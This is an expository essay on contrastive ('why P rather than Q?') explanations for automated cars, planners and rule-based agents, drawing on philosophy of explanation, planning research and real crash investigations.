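# Contrastive explanations for safety-critical autonomous systems and the explanations regulators require

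## What a contrastive explanation is and who asks for one

A contrastive explanation answers a question of the form "why did the system do P rather than Q?" P is what the system did, called the fact, and Q is the alternative the questioner has in mind, called the foil. These terms come from the philosopher Peter Lipton. Miller (2017) adopted them for computer science in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of more than 250 publications in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. One of its main findings was that people rarely want to know every cause of an event; they want to know why it happened instead of what they expected.

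Researchers have become interested in contrastive explanations for safety-critical autonomous systems, meaning machines that act without a human choosing each action and can injure someone when they go wrong. Automated cars are the most familiar example, and others include aircraft and the robots that inspect nuclear waste stores.

A simple crash shows how the explanation someone needs depends on the foil. An automated car is driving with nobody aboard, controlled by its automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while engaged. A cyclist is riding in the next lane. When a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, the automated car brakes hard and stays in its lane, and the car behind hits it. Several people will want to know why the automated car braked, but they will not all be comparing braking with the same alternative.

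The driver behind, who could not see the pedestrian, wants to know why the car braked rather than carried on. An engineer may want to know why it braked rather than changed lane, and the pedestrian may well want to know why it braked only then rather than earlier. "Because a pedestrian stepped out" answers the driver's question but not the engineer's, since a pedestrian in the road is just as good a reason to change lane. Miller gives a similar domestic example, in which someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door and is told that she was hot. That answer works if the foil is leaving the door shut, but not if it is turning on the air conditioning, because the heat would explain either action.

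The answers also come from different parts of the vehicle. *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) divides the core work of an automated vehicle into perception, localisation, planning and control. Perception uses readings from cameras, radar and laser sensors to list nearby objects and the directions they seem to be heading. Localisation works out where the car is on its map. The planner compares possible actions and chooses one, and control turns that choice into steering and brake pressure.

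| The car braked hard rather than... | An answer in the example | Where the answer lies |
|---|---|---|
| carrying on | A pedestrian was in its path and a collision was likely | Perception, then planning |
| changing lane | The cyclist was in the next lane, so the planner rated that move as worse | Planning |
| braking earlier | The van hid the pedestrian until then; or the planner made no allowance for a van that might hide someone | Perception; or planning |
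| braking gently | Gentle braking would not have stopped the car in time | Planning and control |

The question about braking earlier is awkward because its two answers can both be true and call for different repairs: a better-placed sensor for one and a slower approach to parked vans for the other. Omeiza and Kunze note in *Explainability*, a guide for the automotive industry, that some companies now use a single deep-learning model for perception, localisation and planning. This complicates contrastive explanation in general, because such a car may have no separate list of options to read out.

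In March 2025 the robotaxi company Zoox recalled 258 vehicles after crashes like the one in the example. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had investigated sudden braking that led to rear-end collisions. According to NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), Zoox vehicles contributed to four collisions, three of which caused injuries. NHTSA's recall notice (2025) gave two examples of situations that could trigger the braking, a motorcyclist approaching fast from behind and a cyclist entering a nearby crosswalk. Zoox stated that its software may have "reacted over-cautiously" and "incorrectly anticipated a collision". These seem to answer different questions. Over-caution explains why the car braked hard rather than gently, while wrongly anticipating a collision explains why it braked rather than carried on, and places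 the error earlier, in the forecast of the other road user's path.

### Contrastive, counterfactual and faithful

A contrastive question starts from what the system did, while a counterfactual question starts from something that did not happen, such as "what would the car have done if the next lane had been empty?" A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the outcome to change, for example "had the pedestrian stayed on the kerb, the car would have kept its speed". Omeiza and colleagues class the questions people put to a vehicle as contrastive ("why did you not do Y?"), counterfactual ("what would you do if Z?") or factual ("why did you do X?"). They treat "what are you doing?" as a question that does not ask for a cause.

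Contrastive and counterfactual explanations are easy to confuse, partly because a foil is itself something that did not happen. Miller distinguishes them by what one imagines to be different. A foil is a different outcome, such as the car changing lane, whereas a counterfactual, in the sense that matters for causation, starts from a different cause, such as no pedestrian stepping out, and one works out what follows. In practice, answering a contrastive question often requires some what-if reasoning. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) gives the example of a vehicle that took road A. If another route would have taken longer, the explanation is that the vehicle took road A rather than the other route to save time.

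The literature does not use "contrastive" and "counterfactual" consistently. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (2023) treats "why did you not turn right?" as a what-if question about the vehicle's own actions. *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations* (2023) uses "counterfactual" for a contrast whose foil is false and "bi-factual" for a contrast between two things that both happened.

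Investigators can also use bi-factual contrasts, which compare two events that both happened. Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, phrases these with "but" and the ordinary kind with "rather than". For example, an investigator might ask why the car braked hard today but slowed gently beside the same van yesterday, and an engineer can compare the logs of the two events. If the question is why the car braked rather than changing lanes, there is no log of the lane change, so someone has to reconstruct it from the planner or from a simulation.

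Any of these answers can be faithful or merely plausible. A faithful explanation reports what actually produced the system's behaviour. Suppose the ADS had mistaken the van's swinging door for a person and braked for that, a moment before the real pedestrian appeared. "It braked for the pedestrian" would satisfy nearly everyone even though it was false. Miller similarly distinguishes an explanation from a justification, which shows why a decision was good but may not describe how the system reached it. He also points out that the explainer and the person asking may want different things. If the explainer wants to win trust, a convincing account may serve that aim better than the true cause.

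According to Omeiza and Kunze, researchers usually assess an explanation's faithfulness by measurement, for instance by altering a system's inputs and observing what it does. They assess usefulness mostly through user studies. Work on autonomous driving has relied mainly on user studies, so the faithfulness of its explanations remains largely unexamined.

### Who asks, and what they want to know

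Omeiza and colleagues list eleven roles, from passengers and wheelchair users on the pavement to mechanics and insurers. Most cases involve one of six kinds of questioner, including the court, which is not on their list.

A passenger mostly wants to know why the ride differs from the one they expected or asked for. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an automated taxi that uses the passenger's request as the foil, so the foil does not have to be guessed. A language model receives the latest request, the manoeuvre the car has selected and a short description of the surroundings, and decides whether the car should volunteer an explanation. It is instructed to do so only when the manoeuvre clearly conflicts with the request, or delays it, for a clear safety reason, as when the car brakes harshly after the passenger asked for a comfortable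 ride.

Safety operators are the employees who sit in a test vehicle, ready to take over, and they can be hurt by how it drives. Mogg (2026), in *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*, reported that hard braking had injured test drivers at Waymo and Zoox. An operator needs an explanation quickly, to judge whether the machine is working properly. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, give the example of a wheeled robot patrolling a nuclear waste store. Its operator asks why it went to waypoint C instead of waypoint B, and the robot replies that its sensors show an obstacle on the way to B and that it must not collide with obstacles. They suggest attaching an image of the obstacle so that the operator can check the answer. They also warn that a shorter explanation may be safer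 in an emergency.

Engineers ask for contrastive explanations to find the part that needs changing. They can use technical detail that a passenger would not understand, and they gain little from a plausible explanation that identifies the wrong component.

A certifier has to decide whether a system may go into service, usually before there is any crash to ask about. The questions are therefore about what the system would do, or would refuse to do. In the waste store of Luckcuck and colleagues, an inspector asks "why can't you go to Waypoint X?" The software tries out the instruction internally without moving the robot, finds that the plan fails, and reports that X is closer to a storage drum than the rules allow. Certifiers also work with three things that are not explanations of a choice at all:

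- The operational design domain is the set of conditions, such as road type, speed and weather, in which a system is designed to work. A car that brakes badly in snow may still be acceptable if snow is outside its domain and it does not drive there.
- A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of draft United Nations rules, describes it as the means by which a manufacturer demonstrates that it has identified and reduced the hazards. A UN forum approved global rules for these systems in June 2026, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported.
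- Formal verification is mathematical proof that a model of a system meets a stated property, or a counterexample showing that it does not. For the braking car the property might be that the planner never selects a lane it believes to be occupied. A proof of that would reassure the cyclist, and would leave open why the car braked when it did.

Investigators arrive after a crash, and if the car was empty, they may have no driver or witness to interview. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, uses what it calls the Molly problem as its standard illustration of this. An unoccupied self-driving vehicle hits a girl crossing the road alone, and nobody sees it.

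A real crash in January 2026 was fairly similar to the van example. A Waymo car with nobody in it struck a nine-year-old girl outside a school in Santa Monica, California, after she came out from between two stopped vehicles. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes to find their probable cause, published preliminary facts in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). It reported that the car was travelling at 17 mph where the limit was 25 mph, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15-mph zone. The girl reported minor injuries.

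The company and the regulator then chose different foils. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) compares the car with a human driver. It reports that the car had slowed to under 6 mph before contact, and that the company's model estimated a fully attentive human in the same situation would have made contact at about 14 mph. NHTSA's question, in *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), is whether the car showed appropriate caution given the school, the drop-off hour and the children nearby, which implies a comparison with a car that approached differently, perhaps more slowly. Even if Waymo is right about the human driver, the regulator's question remains open. Waymo's figure is also a justification in Miller's sense, because it bears on whether the braking was good but doesn't explain why the software was driving at 17 mph at that spot.

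A court wants to know who should be held responsible for the harm. In a negligence claim, the usual foil is what a reasonably careful person would have done, a standard that is not straightforward to apply to a planner. Faithfulness matters a great deal because the company that supplies the explanation may also be the defendant. Omeiza and Kunze cite a recommendation by Britain's National Physical Laboratory that autonomous systems should store key data from before, during and after an incident, and that investigators should be able to interrogate them afterwards.

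### Kinds of evidence

Testing whether contrastive explanations can do these jobs takes several kinds of evidence, and one kind cannot substitute for another. Arguments from philosophy and psychology can establish what people want to know when they ask why, but they cannot show that a given machine's answer is true. Work on computation shows that a program can produce an answer from a particular planner or network. Little such work existed for cars in 2021. Of the twenty works that Omeiza and colleagues tabulated, two offered contrastive explanations, and Omeiza was the lead author of both. Proofs give the firmest results, but they are about a mathematical model, so they apply to the real vehicle only as far as the model matches it.

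Experiments, usually in a simulator or a survey, show how people respond to an explanation, but participants can be very satisfied with an unfaithful one. Crash reports cover real vehicles and real harm, but there are few of them and the crashes were not selected to be representative. Legal texts specify what a company must hand over and to whom. This is often a record, a report or a safety argument, and it may not explain why the system chose one action over another.

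## The case for explaining one action against an alternative

A crash has many causes, and an explanation has to leave most of them out. In *Causal Explanation*, the philosopher David Lewis lists an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an approaching car that together cause one crash. The list for the braking car includes the pedestrian, the van, the cyclist, working brakes and the rules in the planner. Supporters of contrastive explanation argue that the alternative someone has in mind largely determines which causes to mention.

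The philosopher Bas van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatics of Explanation*, uses N. R. Hanson's example of four people explaining a death on the road. The physician attributes it to haemorrhage, the barrister to the driver's negligence, the carriage-builder to a defective brake block and the town planner to tall shrubbery at the turning. All four may be right, but the town planner takes the bad brakes as given and asks what a clearer view would have changed, and the carriage-builder does the reverse.

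Van Fraassen traces some of this variety to the question itself. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" might mean "rather than some other fruit" or "rather than hand it back to Eve". Hunger explains why he didn't hand it back, but not why he passed over the other fruit. The psychologist Hilton (1991), in *A conversational model of causal explanation*, holds that every why-question has an implicit "rather than". People treat factors common to the actual case and the contrast case as background, and call what remains "the" cause. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) argues that several familiar features of explanation come from how people converse, provided "why" and "because" convey that one thing depends on another.

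Defining what makes an answer favour one alternative over the others is harder. Van Fraassen considers Bengt Hansson's proposal that a good answer makes the fact more probable than the average alternative. But nearly everyone who takes vitamin C for a cold recovers, so the vitamin would count as explaining the recovery even if it did nothing. A car's logs contain many readings that accompany braking without causing it, so an explanation based on probability alone could easily cite one of these instead of the cause.

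### Lipton's Difference Condition

Lipton's Difference Condition says that to explain why P happened rather than Q, one must point to something that caused P and show that no corresponding event was among the things that led up to Q's not happening. The standard example is paresis, a late complication of syphilis. Smith's untreated syphilis explains why he rather than Jones developed paresis, provided Jones did not have syphilis too. If Jones also had syphilis, Smith's syphilis still caused Smith's paresis but does not explain why Smith developed it and Jones did not.

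In *Making a Difference*, Lipton defends contrastive explanation against two rivals. One is to explain the action on its own and then point out that it ruled out the alternative. For example, the car braked because of a pedestrian, and a car that is stopping in its lane is not changing lane. But the same answer would apply equally to every incompatible alternative, and the engineer and the driver behind, who have different alternatives in mind, clearly need different answers.

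The other rival is Lewis's proposal to cite a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q. This correctly excludes the pedestrian from the engineer's answer, since the pedestrian would also have been a cause of changing lane. In Lewis's own example, he went to Monash University rather than Oxford because Monash had invited him. Lipton objects that if Oxford had also invited him, the Monash invitation would still pass Lewis's test but would not explain his choice. Similarly, "the brakes were ready" cites a cause of braking that would not have caused a lane change, but it does not explain why the car braked rather than changed lane if the steering was ready too.

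Lipton admits that his condition is easy to apply only when there are two actual cases to compare, such as Smith and Jones. If someone asks why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, there is only one thermometer and no actual case in which the mercury fell instead. The engineer's question also lacks a second case, because the lane change never happened. Lipton also leaves open how to decide which absence "corresponds" to a cause, and what to do when there are several differences.

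Lipton remarks that the ideal experiment would compare a case with itself in a possible world where the effect did not occur. Nobody can observe that world, but with a software planner an engineer can get fairly close to this comparison by rerunning the planner on the recorded inputs with one value changed.

### Miller's model and the braking car

Miller's 2018 paper expresses the idea mathematically using structural causal models, which the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl had used to define causes. These models consist of variables and equations that compute some of the variables from others. To work out what would have happened otherwise, one sets a variable by hand and recomputes the rest.

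A very small model of the braking car needs three true-or-false inputs. Pedestrian means the planner's data indicate a person ahead. Near means whatever is ahead is close enough to need a response, and LeftLaneFree means the planner's data indicate that the lane to the car's left is empty.

- Brake = Pedestrian AND Near AND NOT LeftLaneFree
- ChangeLane = Pedestrian AND Near AND LeftLaneFree
- Otherwise the car carries on.

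| Case | Pedestrian | Near | LeftLaneFree | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | true | true | false | brake |
| Left lane empty | true | true | true | change lane |
| No pedestrian | false | true | false | carry on |
| Pedestrian far off | true | false | false | carry on |

All three inputs are causes of the braking in the ordinary sense, since changing any one of them would have prevented it. The foil determines which of them belong in a contrastive explanation. Miller's definition roughly requires two values of the same variable, the actual value, which helped to cause the fact, and a different value, which would have helped to cause the foil.

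For "rather than change lane", that pair is LeftLaneFree being false when it could have been true. The explanation omits the pedestrian because a lane change also requires one. For "rather than carry on", the answer is that a pedestrian was present and near. This explanation omits the lane because, had it been free, the vehicle would have changed lane instead of carrying on.

Neither foil happened, so both answers depend on recomputing the model. A bi-factual question compares two events that did happen, such as why the car braked today but changed lane beside the same van yesterday, so an investigator can read the value of LeftLaneFree from both logs. But real events usually differ in many ways at once. The light may have changed, or the company may have updated the software overnight, which would change the equations themselves. Recomputing avoids this problem because the engineer changes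 one input and holds the others fixed.

The model's inputs are the planner's beliefs, so if the "cyclist" was a false detection, the equations still give the occupied lane as the reason. That answer would correctly explain the planner's choice but misdescribe the road. The equations also contain no times, so they cannot explain why the car did not brake earlier. *Modifications of the Miller definition* showed that the general definition inherits counterintuitive results from Halpern and Pearl's original definition of explanation, and proposed two repaired versions.

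### What contrast offers in safety work

Lipton uses the example of his car belching black smoke to show why someone making repairs should ask a contrastive question. A complete scientific explanation, listing every relevant condition and law, may not help him much, because many causes of the smoke also cause the car to run normally, and removing one of them might stop the engine. It would be more useful to learn why the car is smoking rather than running normally.

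The same reasoning applies to an automated car that brakes too hard. The pedestrian detector is a cause of the braking, and an engineer could stop the braking by making the detector less sensitive, but that would be dangerous. Asking why the car braked hard rather than gently directs attention away from the detector, since gentle braking would also have depended on detecting the pedestrian. The engineer also doesn't have to list everything that made the braking inevitable, because the comparison holds fixed the conditions common to both cases, such as the dry road and the working brakes.

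A contrastive explanation helps with repair only if the foil, the alternative to what the car did, is something the car should have done. If the car braked rather than changing lane because a cyclist was in the way, there is nothing to fix. It is more useful to ask why the car braked rather than slowing down before it reached the parked van, because the answer may be that the planner lacks a rule about parked vans.

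Perhaps the best argument for contrastive explanations is that they can be tested. "The car braked rather than changed lane because it took the left lane to be occupied" implies that the same planner, given the same inputs but with the lane empty, would change lane. An engineer can run that case. If the car still brakes, the explanation is wrong or at least incomplete; perhaps the planner never changes lane so close to a pedestrian. "It braked to keep everyone safe" offers no comparable test. People who use formal verification similarly want to know which steps in a counterexample caused the failure.

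Contrast does not always narrow the causes to one, as the "rather than carry on" example showed. *Rethinking Explanations* (2026) develops contrastive explanations for description logics, a family of formal languages. It notes that there is no general way to define the best contrastive explanation, because the explanations for P and for Q may have no features in common. It therefore defines a preferred explanation relative to a stated criterion.

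### Who chooses the foil

Whoever chooses the foil can influence the answer, as the different comparisons that Waymo and NHTSA made after the Santa Monica crash suggest. Credit decisions in the United States are an older example. A lender who refuses an applicant must give specific reasons, and *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) describes two methods that the official guidance suggests for finding them. The lender can compare the applicant either with people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark or with all applicants, and then report the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below that group's average. The two methods could give different but accurate reasons for the same refusal. Barocas and colleagues argue that choosing what to disclose gives businesses a great deal of power, which they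 may use in their own interest.

This can happen even when the explainer is honest. *Why Someone Asked "Why"* (2026) reports experiments on how people infer a questioner's unstated foil. Mostly they reason about what the questioner probably expected before the outcome was known, but the study suggests that explainers may also favour foils for which they have a coherent explanation. Large language models did not follow the human pattern and differed from one another, so the study suggests that people may need to state the foil when they ask chatbots why-questions. The same seems to apply to passengers who question a car that uses a language model to answer them.

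In van Fraassen's account, context selects among factors that are already scientifically relevant and cannot make an irrelevant factor relevant. Changing the foil therefore changes which cause an honest explainer mentions, but does not turn something that made no difference into a cause. This is a good answer to the charge that contrastive explanations are arbitrary, but a weaker one to the worry about abuse, because a company can mislead people by truthfully answering only the convenient questions. It would help if the investigator named the foils and could run the planner on them.

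### Questions without a clear foil

A passenger thrown forward by the braking may ask "why did it do that?" without a particular alternative in mind. Philosophers still disagree about whether every explanation explains a contrast (see Gijsbers 2018). One could always add "rather than not braking" as the foil, but Lipton thinks such a general foil leaves the question too vague. An event can fail to happen in many ways, and each would have had a different history.

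*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) presents a method for software agents that act on explicit beliefs, desires and intentions (BDI). A valid foil is, roughly, something the agent could have done at the same choice point but did not. If the user names no foil, the program works out the explanation for every valid foil and combines the factors.

For the braking car, combining the answers for both foils gives all three inputs, which is the full list of causes that the contrast was supposed to shorten. The occupied lane explains why the car braked rather than changing lane, and the pedestrian and the distance explain why it braked rather than carrying on. Asking the passenger what they had expected would be better, if there is time.

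Other questions are about a pattern, such as "why do these cars keep braking hard?" According to Hilton, people explain a single event by looking for what differs between it and a contrast case, but they attribute a general tendency by looking for what many cases have in common. Suppose Paul helps almost everyone, and almost everyone helps Linda, but Paul had hardly ever helped Linda until today. Something about today explains why he helped her, but he is still a helpful person in general. Similarly, a regulator investigating four rear-end collisions wants to know what they have in common, which even a perfect contrastive explanation of one collision may not reveal.

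### Alternatives that could not have happened

Programs that generate counterfactuals often look for the smallest change to the inputs that would change the outcome. Barocas and colleagues show how this can go wrong, using the example of a lender that considers income and length of employment. An applicant learns that a higher income would have secured the loan and takes a better-paid job. Changing jobs resets the length of employment, so the lender may refuse again. If the applicant had waited for a raise instead, both figures would have risen, and a smaller increase in income might have been enough.

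They trace such failures to four assumptions: that changing a feature corresponds to some real action, that the training data alone can put different features on one scale, that the decision can be treated separately from the rest of a person's life, and that the model is stable, monotonic (increasing a favorable feature never worsens the outcome) and has only two outcomes.

Most of these problems carry over to cars in some form. To check a claim such as "Had the car been travelling 5 mph slower, it would have braked gently", an engineer has to simulate the whole approach again rather than just edit the speed, because a slower car would not yet have been beside the van when the pedestrian stepped out. It is also unclear how large a change in distance should count as equal to a 5 mph change in speed. A car also has more than two possible actions, so a change that stops it braking might make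 it carry on or change lane. Naming the foil at least removes that last ambiguity.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell anticipated part of the difficulty in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). They suggest that several varied counterfactuals are often more informative than the single closest one, and that a program could change income and career together to keep the alternative realistic. Barocas and colleagues reply that giving people more explanations, or letting them explore the effects of changes, eventually risks revealing the whole model, which firms will resist. This is a serious obstacle when explaining decisions to the public, but probably a smaller one when explaining them to a regulator who can inspect the model confidentially.

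Safety investigators also need different explanations from loan applicants, who want to know what to do next. An investigator can use the explanation "Had nobody stepped out, the car would have carried on" even though it recommends nothing. But the alternative must be one that could physically have occurred, because investigators may learn little about how a planner behaves on the road from its response to an impossible combination of inputs.

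### Purposes instead of differences

People who ask why sometimes want to know the purpose of an action. Van Fraassen imagines a father who asks why the porch light is on. His teenage son answers that the switch is closed and electricity is reaching the bulb, but the father wanted an answer like "because we are expecting company". The son's answer would have been right if they had been rewiring the house and the father feared a short circuit. A passenger may likewise prefer the explanation "to avoid the cyclist" to a report on the state of the left lane, and experiments can test whether passengers do.

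The usual reply is that a purpose must also distinguish the action from the alternative. Lewis wanted to go somewhere he had good friends, but he had good friends at both Monash and Oxford, so this does not explain why he chose Monash. Similarly, braking and changing lane would both have avoided the pedestrian, so that purpose does not explain the choice between them, but avoiding the cyclist does. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* allows for this by including preferences among its factors. For example, its coffee-fetching agent gets its own card rather than someone else's partly because it prefers to.

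So purposes and contrasts are compatible, but an explanation that cites a purpose may not be faithful to how the system chose. Nothing in the three equations represents a wish to protect anybody. If a planner assigns a penalty to endangering cyclists and that penalty determined its choice, "to avoid the cyclist" is a faithful explanation. If the planner only follows a rule against entering an occupied lane, the purpose belongs to the engineers who wrote the rule, and it explains why they designed the car that way.

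## Explanations computed from planners and rule-based agents

A planner that puts a price on danger and delay can answer a contrastive question with arithmetic. Suppose the braking car's planner estimates the collision risk and the delay for each action, then chooses the action with the lowest total cost:

cost = 100 × risk + 0.5 × delay in seconds

| Action | Risk | Delay | Cost of risk | Cost of delay | Total |
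|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.02 | 4 s | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Change lane | 0.05 | 1 s | 5.0 | 0.5 | 5.5 |

The car brakes because braking has the lower total penalty. To explain why it braked rather than changed lane, the engineer subtracts the row for braking from the row for changing lane. Changing lane would have added 3.0 for risk and taken off 1.5 for delay, so the car braked because of the extra risk, which comes from the cyclist. Delay favoured the lane change, so it isn't a reason for braking.

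The same figures give a counterfactual explanation. Changing lane has the lower cost when 100 × risk + 0.5 is less than 4.0, which requires a risk below 0.035. The engineer can check this by rerunning the planner with lane-change risks of 0.034 and 0.036, which give costs of 3.9 and 4.1.

The choice would also flip if the risks stayed the same but the weight on risk fell below 50, so "the company gave risk a weight of more than 50" also correctly answers the engineer's question. Someone checking the car's perception needs the answer about the cyclist, while a regulator may care more about the weight, because it shows how the company chose to trade safety against speed.

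This works because anyone with access to the planner can read its options, estimates and weights. The methods below all need goals, rules or costs that a program can inspect and run again. But real planners choose among long sequences of actions, and often someone must compute the alternative before the table can have a second row.

### Replanning with the alternative

In AI research, a planner is a program that takes a description of the possible actions, a starting state and a goal, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. *Explainable Planning* (Fox, Long and Magazzeni, 2017) proposed a way to answer people who would have chosen a different action. The method keeps the plan up to the point of disagreement, inserts the person's action and lets the planner continue from there. *Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions* (Borgo, Cashmore and Magazzeni, 2018)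 says the result should demonstrate that the alternative prevents a valid plan, or at least is no better than the existing one.

Fox and colleagues try this on a standard test problem with two planetary rovers. The planner sends Rover0 to collect a rock sample, and the whole mission takes 53.003 time units. To answer why Rover1 didn't collect the sample, they forbid Rover0 to do it and replan. The new mission takes 63.006 units because Rover1 does all the work.

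The next question is why Rover1 has to do everything. When Fox and colleagues require Rover0 to do something, the planner drives it to a waypoint and leaves it there. When they require it to achieve a goal other than taking the rock sample, the planner finds no plan. Replanning shows that the alternatives are worse, but they have to read the problem description to find out why. Rover0 cannot reach the soil sample, and only Rover1 carries a camera suited to the photograph.

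They also point out that a planner can undo the person's action and return to its original plan. Forbidding it to revisit a state does not fully solve this, because it can still rejoin the original plan several steps later. The program can then report how much longer or more expensive the detour makes the plan, but it has to specify which measure it is using, since one plan may be quicker and another cheaper.

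Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, turned the idea into a working system:

1. The user picks a type of question from a menu and fills in the action, for example "why is action A not used in the plan?"
2. The program writes the foil into the planning problem as a constraint. To force an action into the plan, it creates a new fact that only this action can make true, and adds that fact to the goal.
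3. The user's own planner solves the altered problem.
4. A separate program checks the new plan against the original problem.
5. The user sees both plans side by side, with their costs and differences, and can ask another question.

The menu has seven types of question, including why one action comes before another and why an action happens so early. These types cover about 90% of the questions that 15 people asked about three example plans.

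In one warehouse example, two robots, Tom and Jerry, have to deliver two pallets. The original plan takes 20.003 time units, and Jerry carries both pallets while Tom prepares the shelves. A user might ask why Tom doesn't load the second pallet, since he passes it early on. When the planner has to include that action, the plan takes 23.502 units. Comparing the two plans shows that the extra time comes from Jerry waiting for Tom to leave the shelf where Jerry's pallet belongs.

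The method works less well when the user asks about a pointless action. If the user asks why Tom does not prepare shelf 4, which nobody needs, the planner adds that action and changes little else, producing a plan that takes 23.004 units. Krarup and colleagues therefore built a stricter version in which the forced action must contribute to a goal. The planner met this requirement by having Tom put a pallet down on shelf 4 and pick it up again, which lengthened the plan to 29.003 units. Similarly, a planner for the braking car could satisfy "change lane" by swerving out and back before braking anyway. To prevent this, an engineer would have to specify that the car must avoid the pedestrian by changing lane.

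Every plan for the altered problem is also a valid plan for the original one, because the constraint only removes options. If the planner always found the best plan, a forced alternative could therefore never be better. Krarup and colleagues tested this with 840 randomly generated questions about twelve problems from planning competitions, and some of the alternatives were better than the original plans. The largest improvement shortened a plan of 256 time units by about a third. In such a case, the true answer to "why A rather than B?" is that the planner failed to find B. That answer is useful to an engineer, but it will not satisfy anyone who expected the explanation to defend the plan.

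For each of the twelve problems, the median question added less than four seconds to the planning time, although one question added 117 seconds and another saved 245. An investigator could easily tolerate these delays, but a passenger who has just been thrown forward might not. The planner failed to solve 86 of the 840 altered problems within the time limit, which was three minutes for most of them and six for one. It did not prove any of the 86 unsolvable, so the program could not show the user whether the alternative was impossible or just hard to find.

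These tests show that the system can usually work out what the foil would lead to in the planner's own model, but not that the planner rejected the foil for that reason. In the cost table, the planner computed both rows before it chose, so citing the difference is faithful. In replanning, the program may compute the second row only when somebody asks, and the planner may never have considered that option. The comparison is then closer to a justification in Miller's sense, though an engineer can check it. Krarup and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations cannot directly address questions about the planning process.

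Using the same planner and model at least keeps the explanation tied to the system in use. *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (2019) gives this as the main reason for the design, arguing that users in safety-critical work would not accept an explanation from any planner or model but the one they already trust.

### Naming the rules the alternative would break

If a planner works with explicit rules, a program can name the rules that an alternative plan would have broken. This explains more than stating that the alternative is ten units longer. Heather Merhout and Daniela Inclezan take this approach in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*. A policy-aware agent has rules about what it may and must do, for example that a car must stop at a junction when pedestrians are crossing. The agent can break a rule but incurs a penalty for doing so, and it looks for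 the plan with the lowest total penalty.

Their worked example is a program that schedules hospital nurses subject to twenty such rules. Understaffing a shift adds a penalty of five points plus the number of missing nurses, and ignoring a nurse's preference adds three points. A manager asks why Zelda has 3 February off. The program forbids that day off, solves the problem again and finds a three-point penalty, because Zelda wants her days off to start on a Saturday. It reports that without this day off, every possible schedule would have broken one of the rules.

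For the braking car, the equivalent answer would be that changing lane would have broken the rule against entering an occupied lane. This is easier to understand than a cost of 5.5, and a regulator can look up the rule. This kind of answer works best when the original plan breaks no rules. If braking had also broken one, such as a rule against stopping in moving traffic, the explanation would need to list the penalties for both actions, as the cost table does.

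A more serious problem appeared with a second question, when the manager asked why Howard was not on the day shift on 8 February. With Howard forced onto that shift, the solver could not finish its search, so the program stopped it once five seconds had passed without a new schedule and used the latest one. In that schedule Yanni, who prefers days, had to work a night. The program still reported that "all possible schedules would violate policies", and added that other schedules might violate different ones. An unfinished search cannot establish that. An accurate explanation would have said that the solver had not found a schedule without a violation in the time allowed. The difference would matter a great deal in a safety case, because the claim that no safe alternative existed is much stronger than the claim that none was found.

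### Filtering reasons through a goal-plan tree

Some agents choose from a library of ready-made plans instead of searching for a new one. Programmers arrange the library as a goal-plan tree, in which each goal branches into the steps it requires or the different ways of achieving it. A program can collect the agent's reasons for an action by tracing the tree upward from that action. These reasons are the goals the action served, the beliefs that made it possible or ruled out other options, and the preferences that settled any remaining choice.

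The full list of factors quickly becomes long. Michael Winikoff's *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* uses the foil to filter it. In the coffee example, the agent used its own staff card to get coffee from the kitchen. It could also have bought coffee in a shop or, if a colleague, Ann, had been in her office, used the machine there. The full explanation for getting its own card has six factors, but only two remain if someone asks why it did not get a colleague's card instead.

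| Factor in the full explanation | Kept? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| It wanted kitchen coffee | No | Either card would serve this goal |
| A staff card was available | No | Either card would satisfy this condition |
| Ann was not in her office | No | This ruled out office coffee, not a card |
| It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | No | It had settled this before choosing a card |
| It had its own card | Yes | It could not have used its own card otherwise |
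| It preferred its own card to a colleague's | Yes | This settled the choice |

The algorithm finds the lowest goal in the tree that the fact and the foil share, which is where the choice between them arose. It removes the goals and conditions common to both actions and any choices made higher up. It keeps the conditions for the action itself and the beliefs and preferences that decided the choice at or below that point.

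The algorithm also leaves out the conditions for every earlier action. Winikoff reasons that someone who asks about an action implies it was the first one they did not expect. This is sensible in conversation but could mislead a crash investigator, who may ask why the car braked without accepting that it approached the van at the right speed.

The filter removes only what the two actions share, so it can keep more than Miller's definition would. For example, with the braking car's rules written as a goal-plan tree, the explanation of why the car brakes rather than carries on includes the occupied lane, which Miller's definition leaves out. The filter keeps the lane because carrying on has nothing to do with how the car avoids a pedestrian.

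To measure how much shorter contrastive explanations are, Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees, each with at least 20 nodes and at most five levels. For every action in them, he compared the full explanation with the contrastive explanation for each valid foil. Once the full explanation had more than ten factors, the median length of the contrastive explanation stayed roughly the same however long the full one became. The percentage reduction therefore grows with the length of the full explanation, and is two-thirds in the coffee example.

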